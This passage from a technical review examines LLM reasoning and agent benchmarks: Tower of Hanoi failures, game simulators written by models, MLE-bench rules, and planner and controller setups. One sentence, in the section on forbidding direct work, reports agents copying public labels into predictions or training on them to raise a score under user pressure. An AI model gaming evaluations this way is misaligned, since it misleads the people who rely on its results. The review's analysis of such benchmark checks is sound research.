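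In another reply, Khan and colleagues called the collapse an "agentic gap". *The STAR-XAI Protocol* (2025) summarises their argument as being that the models failed at execution in a restrictive test, which didn't show that they couldn't reason. If so, models should do better when they can act step by step and see the results.

### One move at a time

Several groups tried splitting the Tower of Hanoi across shorter answers, and the failures mostly persisted. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves in each call and started the next call from the position it had reached. No single answer was long, but the model still failed consistently from about eight disks up. When two copies of the model took turns, they began to struggle at four disks. They mostly made legal moves but went back and forth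 without finishing.

*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 with a tool that moved one disk at a time, refused illegal moves and reported the new position. The models failed on smaller puzzles than when they wrote the whole solution in one answer, often because they got stuck in loops. None of the one-answer runs were cut short. Su and colleagues ran each condition only once, so the exact puzzle sizes at which the models began to fail are uncertain.

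This tool did much less than an interpreter would. It kept track of the disks, but the model still had to choose every move. Writing out the whole solution may even have been easier, because a model can recite a familiar sequence instead of working out what to do from an unfamiliar position.

Short calls can work if something corrects the mistakes. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the puzzle with 20 disks, making more than a million moves without a single error. Each call received the current position and returned one move and the position that followed. The harness repeated the call until one answer was *k* votes ahead of every other, and it discarded responses that looked unreliable, such as those in the wrong format. If a single call is right with probability *p* and there is only one plausible wrong answer, then

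**P(the right move wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)**

Suppose *p* is 99%. With *k* = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in 970,000 moves, so a run of 1,048,575 moves has about a 34% chance of being perfect. With *k* = 4, the chance is about 99%. This works only if the right move is the most likely answer at every step. If a wrong move is the most likely answer, a larger *k* makes the vote more likely to choose it.

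The models worked out the moves here without an interpreter, and small models without built-in reasoning were good enough. But the system made millions of calls and used far more tokens on the task, whereas writing a program reduces the number needed. Meyerson and colleagues also decided in advance that each call would make one move, so their result is evidence about execution and not about finding a plan.

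| What the model had to produce | Result on the Tower of Hanoi | Source |
|---|---|---|
| All the moves in one answer | Collapse from seven or eight disks | Shojaee and colleagues |
| A few moves per call | Consistent failure from about eight disks | Dellibarda Varela and colleagues |
| One move per tool call | Collapse earlier than in one answer | Su and colleagues |
| One move per call, chosen by vote | 20 disks with no errors | Meyerson and colleagues |
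| A program | 15 disks, usually correct in a few trials | Lawsen |

The models of 2025 therefore knew a plan for this puzzle. The main reason they failed at eight disks was that they couldn't carry out the plan for hundreds of moves without a mistake, not the length of the output. This doesn't show how well they could plan for a puzzle whose solution they had never seen.

River Crossing shows that a long answer can be easy. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only puzzles that have a solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably got 100 pairs across the river in a four-seat boat, which takes almost 200 crossings. One pair can row back and forth, taking another pair across each time. The model had much more trouble with five pairs and three seats, where very few sequences work.

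### How sudden was the collapse?

The breakdown that Shojaee and colleagues describe is sudden partly because of the puzzle. If a model makes one mistake in every 370 moves, whatever the number of disks, it will solve seven disks 71% of the time, eight disks 50%, nine disks 25% and ten disks 6%. On a graph of success against number of disks, this looks like a collapse, although the model is equally reliable on every move.

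But a constant error rate doesn't explain everything. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves. If it had made a mistake every 45 moves or so, as the early failures at eight disks suggest, it would have solved five disks only half the time. With 12 disks it sometimes failed before move 50, although it got past move 100 with ten. So it either made more mistakes per move on larger puzzles or stopped following the procedure.

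The effects of length and size are easier to separate if the number of disks stays the same. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) always used ten disks and varied only how many of the first moves the model had to write. It also shuffled the disks' labels so that models couldn't recite a memorised solution. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew, and the curve matched a mathematical model in which small random errors accumulate. That match doesn't rule out other causes, but this is better evidence about execution than a test that lengthens the solution by adding disks.

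Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out accumulating errors by running DeepSeek-R1 with no randomness in its choice of tokens. Its accuracy still collapsed, at eight disks instead of nine. But this test only removes errors caused by that randomness. If the model's most likely token is wrong, it will make the same mistake every time.

Some failures don't look like slips in a long calculation. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes an attempt at the seven-disk Tower of Hanoi by Qwen3-4B, a small model. The model made its first illegal move at step 23 but continued to step 63, where its output claimed that all the disks had arrived. Sixty-three moves is the minimum for six disks, while seven disks need at least 127.

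### Newer models on the same puzzles

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, April 2026) reported the same pattern on nine puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, Sudoku and Rubik's Cube. It tested six models, among them GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Accuracy often fell by more than 50% once a puzzle passed a certain size, and longer reasoning didn't reliably help.

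Utsho and colleagues assume that a model with real algorithmic reasoning would get worse gradually, while one that relies on patterns would collapse. The Tower of Hanoi can't test this. Each added disk doubles the number of moves, so even a small constant error rate per move produces a steep drop in accuracy, for which they give the formula. A sharp fall is more informative on a puzzle whose solutions grow slowly.

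Results on individual puzzles are more encouraging. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) found that Gemini 3.0 Pro succeeds at block-stacking problems by using its reasoning tokens as working memory, and still performs well when the problems are disguised. If a Hanoi move is no harder than one of the 2,176 additions that GPT-5 completed in the experiment by Sinha and colleagues, GPT-5 should be able to solve 11 disks, which take 2,047 moves, most of the time. But a move may well be harder, since the model has to remember where every disk is.

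Even with more reasoning tokens, models still need interpreters for tasks like these. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, which are newer than any model in these Hanoi tests, needed code for the deepest levels of Koplow and colleagues' task.

A new Hanoi test would be more useful if it recorded why a model fails. *LEAD* (2026) gives models the best strategy and has them write the position of the disks after every move. This shows whether a model chose the wrong move from a correctly recorded position or chose the right move and then recorded the new position wrongly, which a bare list of moves can't show. The tool that Su and colleagues used would prevent only the second mistake.

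## What does a score show when the model's program plays the game?

The Tower of Hanoi program prints a fixed list of moves, but a program that plays against an opponent has to choose each move from the current position. A model that plays directly uses tokens on every move, whereas a program it has written can examine thousands of positions without using any. If the program wins, the model may have understood the rules well or written good code, or the win may be due mostly to the program's search algorithm.

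### From rules to a simulator

Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules of a game and records of five games played with random moves. The model then wrote a code world model, a Python simulator of the game. Its functions list the legal moves, return the position after a move, and report when the game is over and who won.

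The harness turned every move in the records into tests, such as checking whether the simulator reached the recorded next position. When a test failed, the model read the error message and revised the code, until every test passed or it had used 500 calls. The model needed two calls on average for Connect Four and about 17 for backgammon. For gin rummy, it used all 500 and its code still failed some tests.

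The simulator only knows the rules. To choose moves, Lehrach and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, a standard algorithm from 2006. Before each move, it plays many trial games inside the simulator. In a position it has already explored, it tries the move *a* with the highest value of

**Q(a) + c √(ln N / n(a))**

where *Q*(*a*) is the average result of that move so far, *n*(*a*) is how often the algorithm has tried it, *N* is how often it has visited the position, and *c* is a constant. The first term favours moves that have worked, and the second favours moves it has rarely tried. When a trial reaches a new position, the algorithm usually estimates its value by finishing the game with random moves, then updates the averages along the way.

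Lehrach and colleagues ran 1,000 trials before each move. In most games, they played each new position to the end ten times at random, so one move could involve up to 10,000 playouts. The algorithm contains no strategy for any particular game, but it often plays well with a correct simulator.

### Winning by forfeit

The program played ten games against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its own moves and could reason before each one. Gemini had the same rules and sample games but no list of legal moves, and it lost if it made an illegal move. Lehrach and colleagues report that the program beat or matched Gemini in nine of the ten games. The table shows the results for the five games without hidden information, two of which they invented: tic-tac-toe on a larger board and a small variant of chess. Its last column shows the program's results against the same search running on the game's true code.

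| Game (200 matches) | Wins–losses–draws against Gemini | Wins by forfeit | Wins–losses–draws against search on true code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | 200–0–0 | 200 | 15–185–0 |
| Connect Four | 200–0–0 | 3 | 97–103–0 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 5–0–195 | 0 | 0–0–200 |
| Larger tic-tac-toe | 182–17–1 | 0 | 125–75–0 |
| Small chess | 200–0–0 | 189 | 67–60–73 |

Every win at backgammon and almost every win at small chess was a forfeit, so those scores are very weak evidence of how well the program plays. The Connect Four results are much better evidence of strong play.

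The forfeits show a gap between stating rules and following them. Gemini kept losing at small chess by forfeit, yet the simulators it wrote for the same game predicted every test move correctly. Some forfeits may have had other causes, such as running out of time, and the forfeits are not evidence that the model failed to understand the rules.

At gin rummy, the program won easily because Gemini forfeited at least 99% of its matches. But the simulator was wrong about roughly a quarter of the test moves, and the program itself forfeited 94% of the time against an opponent that searched using the game's true code. At Hand of War, a card game that Lehrach and colleagues invented, the program won 68 matches against Gemini and lost 118. It did no better against an opponent that moved at random.

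### The same search with a different simulator

The true-code player is a valuable control because it uses the same search without any of the model's code. Lehrach and colleagues conclude that the two players are similarly good. Most of the table fits that conclusion, but in backgammon the program lost 185 of 200 matches. Its simulators had predicted 99.93% of test moves correctly, and it's unclear whether the few remaining errors explain so many losses.

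But they used the true-code player only as an opponent for the program and didn't report matches between that player and Gemini. It would very probably beat Gemini at Connect Four too. If so, the 200 wins show that tree search plays Connect Four better than Gemini does. The model wrote a simulator about as good as the real one, which is much easier than playing well.

Lehrach and colleagues also kept the simulator but replaced the search with a small neural network, which they trained by trial and error inside the simulator. At Connect Four, the network won 92 of 100 matches against Gemini when it moved first but only 2 of 100 when it moved second, and it lost all 200 of its matches against the tree search. The network had practised only against random moves, so it may have been a poor player. Still, the model supplied the same kind of simulator in both cases, and wins as second player fell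 from 100 with the tree search to 2 with the network.

### Simulators that passed the check and still lost

*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) examines whether passing the tests is enough. It first repeats the comparison with GPT-5.4-mini, whose program beat the same model's direct play 29–1 at Connect Four. The direct player made no illegal moves, so the program won none of those games because its opponent broke the rules.

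Aguilar Martín then added a rule to the small chess game. If neither side has won after 100 moves, the player with more pieces wins. This rule decided only 2.5% of random games, but a quarter to a half of games between search programs reach 100 moves, depending on the measurement.

A test based on random games can easily miss such a rule. If a rule matters in a share *r* of random games, the chance that it never comes up in *N* of them is

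**(1 − r)ᴺ**

The chance that the test misses the omission of this rule is 36% with 40 games, 13% with 80 and 0.6% with 200. Multiplying this chance by the drop in win rate from omitting the rule gives the expected harm from relying on the test. The harm comes mainly from omitting rules that are rare in random play but common in skilled play. Omitting a rule that is common in random play rarely causes trouble, because the test catches it, and omitting one that matters in neither kind of play is harmless.

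| Simulator used for the search | Win rate against search on the true game (%) |
|---|---|
| Hand-written, all rules | 49.5 |
| Hand-written, without the extra rule | 40.4 |
| Written by GPT-5.4-mini from all the rules | 47.1 |
| Written by GPT-5.4-mini without the extra rule, and passed the test | 34.5 |

Draws count as half a win. The first two rows differ only in the missing rule, so they give the cleanest estimate of how much its absence lowers the score, about 9 points. The model-written simulator without the rule did even worse, probably because it had other small errors. It passed the test in 9 of 20 attempts, and in all 9 the rule happened not to come up in the 40 games.

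Aguilar Martín had left the rule out of the description, so GPT-5.4-mini didn't misunderstand it here. The model also never worked out the rule from examples in 120 runs, which covered two model sizes and up to 200 games in the first batch. Aguilar Martín then found a fault in the harness, which cut off error messages after 200 characters and never showed the expected result, so the models had hardly seen the evidence. Twelve more runs with complete messages also failed, and in nine of them the model corrected everything except the positions where the rule applied.

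This is good evidence that these models translated rules into code and didn't infer this rule from examples. It covers only one rule and one family of models, so it doesn't show that newer models would fail. Either way, it is sound practice to give the model the complete rules and to test the simulator on positions that a strong player reaches. In a game called Beacon, a deliberately faulty simulator passed 8,156 checks but lost every match. Replacing one of the 2,000 random test games with a game played by a strong program exposed the fault.

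### Code that checks moves and code that chooses them

Google DeepMind's *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's code in a more limited way. In one competition, 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses at chess came from illegal moves, so *AutoHarness* has Flash write a function that checks whether a move is legal. Flash still chooses the moves, but must choose again if the function rejects one. Flash revised its code using feedback from the game, in about 15 rounds on average.

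With this checker, Flash won 56.3% of its matches against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro across 16 two-player games, and lost 38.2%. Flash with the checker also won 64.8% of its matches against Flash without one. Both sides used the same model in that second comparison, so the advantage came from the checker and the extra attempts it allowed. Lou and colleagues had removed the lists of legal moves that some games normally provide, which presumably also made direct play harder, so a checker might add less in the original games.

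On 16 one-player games, they also let the code choose every move, with no model calls during play.

| Player | Average reward |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 without reasoning | 0.635 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.673 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.707 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a move checker | 0.745 |
| GPT-5.2 with high reasoning | 0.844 |
| Program written by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.870 |

The program scored 0.026 higher on average than GPT-5.2 with high reasoning, but it did better in only three games and worse in five. Both had perfect scores in the other eight. The program's lead came from large wins at a few puzzles, such as a peg-jumping puzzle where it scored 1.000 against 0.429. GPT-5.2 played each game only five times, so the lead is weak evidence that the program was better overall.

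Flash also revised the program about 89 times on average, using the rewards from earlier attempts, while GPT-5.2 started each game without any. A fairer comparison would let GPT-5.2 play the same number of practice games and keep notes. Lou and colleagues put the cost of testing the GPT-5.2 models at about $640 and the program's at nearly zero, but that leaves out the cost of writing the program. The saving is much larger for someone who plays the same game thousands of times than for someone who plays it once.

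The checker wasn't perfect in play, either. It had reached 100% legal moves in test runs on all 145 games, but in seven of the 16 one-player games, between 0.1% and 3.4% of the moves were illegal. The test runs may have used moves that the code itself proposed, whereas in play the code had to judge the model's proposals. If so, the check again covered the wrong positions.

### Which part of the win belongs to the model?

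Let *W* be a player's win rate against a fixed set of opponents. The program's advantage over direct play can be split as follows:

**W(written) − W(direct) = [W(true) − W(direct)] − [W(true) − W(written)]**

*W*(written) uses the model's simulator and *W*(true) uses a correct hand-written one, both with the same search and the same number of trials. The first bracket is the advantage of search over direct play, which does not depend on the model's code. The second is the loss caused by errors in that code. If the model writes a perfect simulator, the second bracket is zero and the size of the win depends entirely on the first.

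Three more controls would help:

- Give the direct player a list of legal moves. Any improvement shows how much it had been losing to illegal moves, which matters most in games like backgammon.
- Run the program with 10, 100 and 1,000 trials per move. If the win disappears at 10, a correct simulator was not enough without a lot of search. *OptiArena* (2026), in which models write game-playing programs, limits the time and memory that a program can use on each move.
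- Ask the model about individual positions in words. If it describes a rule correctly but its simulator gets the rule wrong, the problem is in the code.

Testers can also check the code in stages. Serapio, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models*, first check that a simulator runs, then that it behaves consistently in random games, and finally that it handles about five scenarios based on the rules, such as a draw at the maximum number of turns. These scenarios could test a rare rule that random games miss, if the description includes it. When they trained a small model to write simulators, training on worked examples made more of its code valid, while rewards for passing the checks helped the code follow the rules, a difference that a single pass rate would have hidden.

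### When the rules forbid direct work

In these games, either kind of player may win in any way it can, but benchmarks for machine-learning engineering often forbid the language model from doing the task itself. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) gave agents 75 competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build predictive models. In one, the task is to detect insults in 2,235 online comments. A language model could probably label the comments quite well by reading them, but under the rules a separate model must produce the predictions, and the agent "may not hand-label the data".

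The agent has no budget for making the predictions directly, but it has up to 24 hours and a graphics processor to build something that makes them. This rule is meant to stop agents from recalling answers they saw in training and to keep the test about engineering. A low score therefore doesn't show that a model can't recognise an insult. The rule also doesn't fully separate direct from delegated work, because an agent can put its own knowledge into a program, for example as a list of insulting words.

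The rule is hard to enforce. Chan and colleagues had a language model check the logs of every medal-winning run for predictions that the agent had written by hand. It flagged 14.1% of such runs by OpenAI's o1-preview, but people who reviewed the flagged runs found no violations, so disqualifying them automatically would have removed valid results.

Newer benchmarks use similar checks. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), where agents train a given language model, another agent inspects their code to see whether they trained only that model and kept the test data out of training. *1GC-7RC* (2026) audits logs, files and tool calls, and disqualifies runs that break its rules. These checks are reasonable, because in experiments described in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), some agents copied the public labels into their predictions or trained on them when users kept pressing them to raise a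 public score.

A benchmark doesn't need to ban direct work if its token budget is too small for the agent to do the whole task that way. In *Agent in a Bottle*, Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026) gave agents between 2.6 and 5.6 million items to label, such as pairs of search queries and products, with a budget of 5 million tokens. That is less than two tokens per item, so an agent can label a sample itself but must build something that uses fewer tokens to label the rest. They also measured how well each model labels 1,000 items directly, which MLE-bench doesn't do.

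In 48 of 60 runs, the agent's solution scored clearly below the same model's direct answers. On one task, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 both scored about 0.44 when answering directly, but their solutions scored 0.405 and 0.154. On the search-query task, Claude Opus 5's solution scored about 82% as high as its direct answers and cost $26 instead of an estimated $17,000.

A low score here can still have several causes. On a task of detecting AI-written text, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.500, the score an agent gets for submitting nothing. It may have built a useless detector or run out of budget before delivering one. Sonthalia and colleagues also included a fixed script that spends the whole token budget on labels from a cheap model, then trains a small model on them. In 31 of the 60 runs, the better of two versions of this script beat the agent, which decided for itself how to use the budget.

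## Is directing the work a skill separate from doing it?

In half of the runs by Sonthalia and colleagues, a fixed script made better use of the token budget than an agent that decided how to use it. The models labelled items well when they answered directly, so at least part of the problem was in how they directed the work. To test the skill of directing separately, a tester needs a standard for good decisions about what to do next, and has to change who makes those decisions while the same model keeps doing the work.

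### What is another attempt worth?

Metareasoning is reasoning about what to think about next and when to stop. Russell and Wefald gave it its central quantity in 1991, the value of a computation:

**VOC(c) = expected improvement in the final decision − expected cost**

In *Learning to select computations* (2017), both terms cover the computation *c* and the best sequence of computations that could follow it. When no computation has a positive value, the agent should stop and act.

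Suppose that a question has two possible answers and a model picks the right one 70% of the time, independently on each attempt. A right answer earns 100 points, each attempt deducts 2, and the model may make up to three. A second attempt alone doesn't raise accuracy, because the answer stays the same if the two attempts agree, and the agent can only guess between them if they disagree. But a third attempt can settle a disagreement, which happens 42% of the time. Making a third attempt in those cases raises accuracy to 78.4%, a gain worth 8.4 points. The value of making the second attempt is therefore 8.4 − 2 − 0.42 × 2 = 5.56 points. If each attempt deducted 8 points, the value would be negative and the agent should stop after one.

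Even this small example requires thinking through everything that might follow. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) notes that the exact value of a computation is generally intractable, and describes a shortcut that assumes the agent will stop right after the next computation. Under this shortcut, the second attempt in our example is worth −2 points, so the agent would stop too early.

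Working out what to do next also takes computation. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) argues that a good reasoner will often do worse with perfect metareasoning than with none, because it uses more computation to reach the same solution. An intermediate amount of metareasoning can still do better than either. In language-model agents, thinking and acting are also hard to separate. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) points out that a single tool call can both return information and change something in the environment.

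### One model plans and another writes the code

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation*, had one model describe a solution in numbered steps, without code, and another turn those steps into a program. The planner could write up to 2,048 tokens and the coder up to 8,192, both with any optional reasoning mode switched off. Each planner wrote three plans per problem, and every coder received the same three. The table shows what percentage of 175 Python problems from LiveCodeBench two models of similar size solved.

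| Coder | No plan | Plan by Qwen3-8B | Plan by Ministral-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 24.6 | 26.3 | 23.6 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 29.1 | 29.0 | 25.9 |

Ministral was the better coder whichever plans it used, but Qwen's plans were better for both coders. If planning and coding were one skill, the same model should have been better at both. The gaps are only about five problems, but the 14B versions of the two models showed the same pattern, and the 8B Qwen's plans were also better for both coders on a second benchmark. However, Ministral did no better with Qwen's plans than with no plan.

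On one problem, Qwen made a plan that it couldn't program correctly but Ministral could, although neither model solved the problem alone. The problem concerns the smallest and largest elements of every subsequence with up to *k* elements. Qwen planned to sort the numbers and count how many subsequences each one is the smallest or largest element of, instead of listing all the subsequences. Wang and colleagues chose this case to illustrate that directing work can be a separate ability from doing it, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

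Plans from a much stronger model had a larger effect:

| Coder | No plan (%) | Own plan (%) | Plan by GPT-5.6 Sol (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 18.9 | 17.1 | 26.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 24.6 | 25.0 | 50.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.4 | 31.6 | 53.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.7 | 50.7 | 72.2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 65.1 | 56.6 | 73.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.7 | 66.9 | 66.9 |

With GPT-5.6 Sol's plans, a 4-billion-parameter model solved nearly twice as many problems as a 32-billion-parameter model did alone. Both DeepSeek models used the plans better than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Wang and colleagues conclude that a large planner can work well with a small coder, which is right as practical advice.

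These gains are harder to interpret as evidence about direction, though. The prompt required each plan to include the data structures, the control flow and the important operations in order. Choosing those is often most of the work on a hard programming problem, and the coder mainly has to translate them into Python, so GPT-5.6 Sol may have done much of the task itself. Still, the translation isn't trivial, since Gemma-3-4B gained only 7 points from the same plans.

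DeepSeek V4.1 Flash lost 8.6 points when it followed its own plans. The prompt forbade the planner from deliberating or correcting itself, so the model may have committed to a method too early. Without a plan, it could work on the problem in text before writing its program.

### When the plan contains the answer

A shorter plan leaves the planner less room to do the task. In *Think First, Diffuse Fast* (March 2026), St Sauver varied the limit on the plan from 25 to 200 tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the plans, and LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, followed them. A diffusion language model starts with a blank answer and fills in its tokens over many steps, working on all positions at once. The tasks included GSM8K's school word problems and Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three numbers to reach a target.

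| Limit on the plan (tokens) | GSM8K (%) | Countdown (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No plan | 75.6 | 19.1 |
| 25 | 79.5 | 17.6 |
| 50 | 83.0 | 16.8 |
| 100 | 87.2 | 31.2 |
| 150 | 88.0 | 39.5 |
| 200 | 87.7 | 39.5 |

A 25-token plan has room for a hint such as "find the daily total, subtract what was eaten", and plans of that length already raised GSM8K scores by about 4 points. With 100 tokens, the planner can often finish the calculation. St Sauver searched the GSM8K plans for the correct answers and found that 212 of 1,319 contained an answer that didn't appear in the problem, which means the planner had done the task in those cases.

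LLaDA solved 88.7% of the problems whose plans leaked the answer and 80.1% of the 1,022 whose plans didn't contain it. The other 85 plans contained the answer, but the number was already in the problem. St Sauver concludes that leaks explain at most 1.4 of the 11.6 points gained with 100-token plans. The 1.4 is the 8.6-point difference between the two solve rates multiplied by the 16% of plans with a leak.

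But the true figure could be higher, because this estimate assumes that LLaDA would have solved 80.1% of the leaked problems with a plan that didn't give the answer away. A safer estimate attributes the whole gain on those problems to the leak. The breakdown comes from a run with shorter answers, in which LLaDA scored 69.0% without plans and 82.0% with them. If the 212 problems were of average difficulty, they account for about 3.2 of those 13 points. Leaks would then explain about a quarter of the improvement, and the rest of the plan would still explain most of it.

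St Sauver also altered the plans to find out which parts mattered. The model scored 59.3% when the plan's strategy was wrong, far below its score without a plan. It scored 74.5% when the strategy was correct but the numbers were altered, almost the same as without a plan. St Sauver infers that the model follows a plan's strategy and ignores its values. But the right baseline is the 86.9% it scored with intact plans, so altering the numbers removed essentially the entire benefit.

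However, wrong numbers may have confused the model. Plans that described the approach in a sentence or two, without numbers, are better evidence. They scored 85.7%, only 1.5 points less than plans that also listed the key numbers, so strategy probably accounted for most of the gain on GSM8K.

The Countdown result is more suspicious, because the plans may have solved some of the puzzles themselves. The score jumped between 50 and 100 tokens, and St Sauver suggests that a useful plan has to include intermediate values. In a puzzle with three numbers, the intermediate value is nearly the whole solution. With the same plans, an ordinary language model, Llama 3.1 8B, also rose from 19.1% to 31.2%, as expected if the plans had solved certain puzzles for both models. The count of leaked answers covers only GSM8K, so it can't show whether this happened on Countdown.

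The choice of planner gives better evidence that planning and doing are separate skills. Llama 3.1 8B solved 82.0% of the GSM8K problems on its own, and LLaDA solved 75.6%. With Llama's plans, LLaDA's score fell slightly, to 74.0%. Llama's ability to solve the problems was evidently not enough for it to write useful plans in 100 tokens.

### Scoring a plan without carrying it out

*OrchBench* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2026) tests plans without carrying out the tasks, so a plan can't give away the answer. Models were given a list of 10 to 1,000 subtasks and their dependencies, and had to divide the subtasks among up to 100 agents. The plan also had to specify which results each agent passes to the others and how much to compress them, because each agent can hold only a limited amount of text.

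A simulator then calculates what would happen, without calling any workers. A subtask starts when its agent is free and all the results it needs are ready. Its quality depends on the geometric mean of those results' quality. If the plan doesn't pass a needed result from one agent to another, the simulator halves the quality of that result. A subtask that needs two perfect results but receives only one would have a quality of √(1 × 0.5), or about 0.71, which would also lower the quality of every subtask that depends on it. The final score is the average of quality, speed and token efficiency.

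The best planner depended on the number of subtasks. GPT-5.5 led with 10, GLM-5.1 with 20, Claude Opus 4.8 with 50 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 100. With 100 subtasks, Gemini forgot 0.07 transfers per plan on average, while Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini, a weaker model, forgot 22.7. Ren and colleagues then repaired the plans and ran the simulator again:

| Plans | Quality, Gemini | Quality, Doubao |
|---|---|---|
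| As written | 0.690 | 0.443 |
| Missing transfers added | 0.697 | 0.663 |
| Missing transfers added, compression without loss | 0.933 | 0.933 |

Ren and colleagues present this result as proof that their two penalties let the benchmark tell planners apart. The result also shows that the benchmark measures a narrow ability, since most of the gap between a strong and a weak planner came from forgotten transfers, which a few lines of code in the harness could add. The benchmark also supplies the subtasks, so it doesn't test how well a planner divides up a task, which is a large part of directing it.

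The simulator was checked by running six models' plans in Claude Code. Simulated scores correlated at 0.816 with the quality of the real results, but this figure is fragile with only six models. Leaving one out moves it to between 0.42 and 0.95, depending on which. The simulator also failed to predict how much time and how many tokens the real runs used, although speed and token efficiency make up two thirds of its score.

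A small experiment is more convincing. On 20 tasks, Ren and colleagues added at most one transfer that the simulator recommended and left the rest of the plan alone. The average score of the real runs rose from 3.75 to 4.15 out of 5, so missing transfers seem to matter outside the simulator too.

### A different controller for the same workers

In real runs, a controller sees results as they arrive and can change its plan. In *AORCHESTRA*, Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a system whose controller can only delegate or submit an answer. The controller writes each worker's instructions and chooses what tools and information the worker gets. They tried different models as the controller, kept Gemini 3 Flash as the worker, and tested the system on GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require searching the web, reading files and similar steps.

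| Controller | Correct (%) | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| None, a single Gemini 3 Flash agent | 49.1 | $0.07 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.0 | $0.36 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained to delegate | 68.5 | $0.68 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0 | $0.79 |

The workers were the same model throughout, so the 23-point gap between the two untrained controllers must come from what the controllers did. Training Qwen on 2,000 examples of Gemini delegating closed half the gap, and Ruan and colleagues conclude that directing work can be learned.

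However, the trained controller made 56% more attempts and cost nearly twice as much per task, so it may have improved partly by learning to keep trying. The test gives the controller no tools for doing the work directly, but the controller still writes the final answer, where a stronger model can add its own knowledge or correct a worker's mistake.

### "Thinking Before Thinking"

In *Thinking Before Thinking* (Meta, September 2026), Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues used the same model as controller and worker and changed the procedure for deciding what to do. Their controller goes through four stages in every cycle: Assess, Propose, Evaluate and Dispatch.

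Suppose the task is to prove a theorem. In the Assess stage, the controller reads the workers' new results and updates a short summary. It might note that the main argument looks sound but one lemma is unproved. In the Propose stage, it lists possible next steps, such as checking the lemma or trying a different proof. It doesn't see the remaining budget at this stage, so it has less reason to discard an idea that would use a lot of it before considering the idea.

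In the Evaluate stage, the controller rates the value of each option as high, medium or low by weighing its expected gain against how much of the budget it would use. The model makes this estimate of the value of a computation in response to a prompt, without calculating anything. In the Dispatch stage, the controller writes the workers' instructions and chooses which earlier results each worker will see. When it decides to stop, it must submit a result already in memory, so it can't write a new answer itself.

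Every model call counts against the same budget:

**b(t+1) = b(t) − c(t) − w(t)**

Here *b*(*t*) is the number of calls left at the start of cycle *t*, *c*(*t*) is the number the controller uses in that cycle, and *w*(*t*) is the number all the workers use. If the controller uses one call for each of its four stages and starts six workers that make one call each, a budget of 100 calls allows 10 cycles and 60 worker calls. A controller that decides in a single call could run 14 cycles and 84 worker calls. The staged controller therefore gets 24 fewer worker calls, which it has to make up for with better decisions.

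The comparison system, direct control, decides in a single call. It uses the same model and workers, but it reads the full history of the run instead of a summary. Dahal and colleagues tested both systems on 30 hard proof problems, the 120 visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, and LongCoT-mini, 507 problems that need long chains of reasoning. On these three benchmarks, each worker was a single model call without tools. The fourth benchmark, ProgramBench, has 200 tasks in which coding agents rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy they can run but not inspect. The caps were 100 calls on the first three benchmarks and 1,200 on ProgramBench.

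| Model | Control | Proofs (%) | ARC-AGI-2 (%) | LongCoT-mini (%) | ProgramBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Direct | 82.7 | 77.5 | 53.5 | 46.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Staged | 91.3 | 84.2 | 62.7 | 48.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | Direct | 93.3 | 75.8 | 64.7 | 63.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | Staged | 94.6 | 79.2 | 65.1 | 71.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Direct | 78.0 | 77.5 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Staged | 80.2 | 80.0 | 66.5 | 67.2 |

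Staged control scored higher in all 12 comparisons. Some of the gaps are tiny, such as GPT-5.5's two extra problems on LongCoT-mini, but such a consistent result is unlikely to be luck. The procedure for directing the work can change a score even when the model stays the same.

### Better decisions, or more of them?

On ProgramBench, GPT-5.5's score with staged control rose from 64.1% with 400 calls to 71.5% with 1,200, while its score with direct control stayed near 64%. But direct control used only about 18% of the same nominal budget of 1,200 calls, or roughly 216, while the three models with staged control used between 89% and 101%. The total can pass 100% because workers that have already started are allowed to finish.

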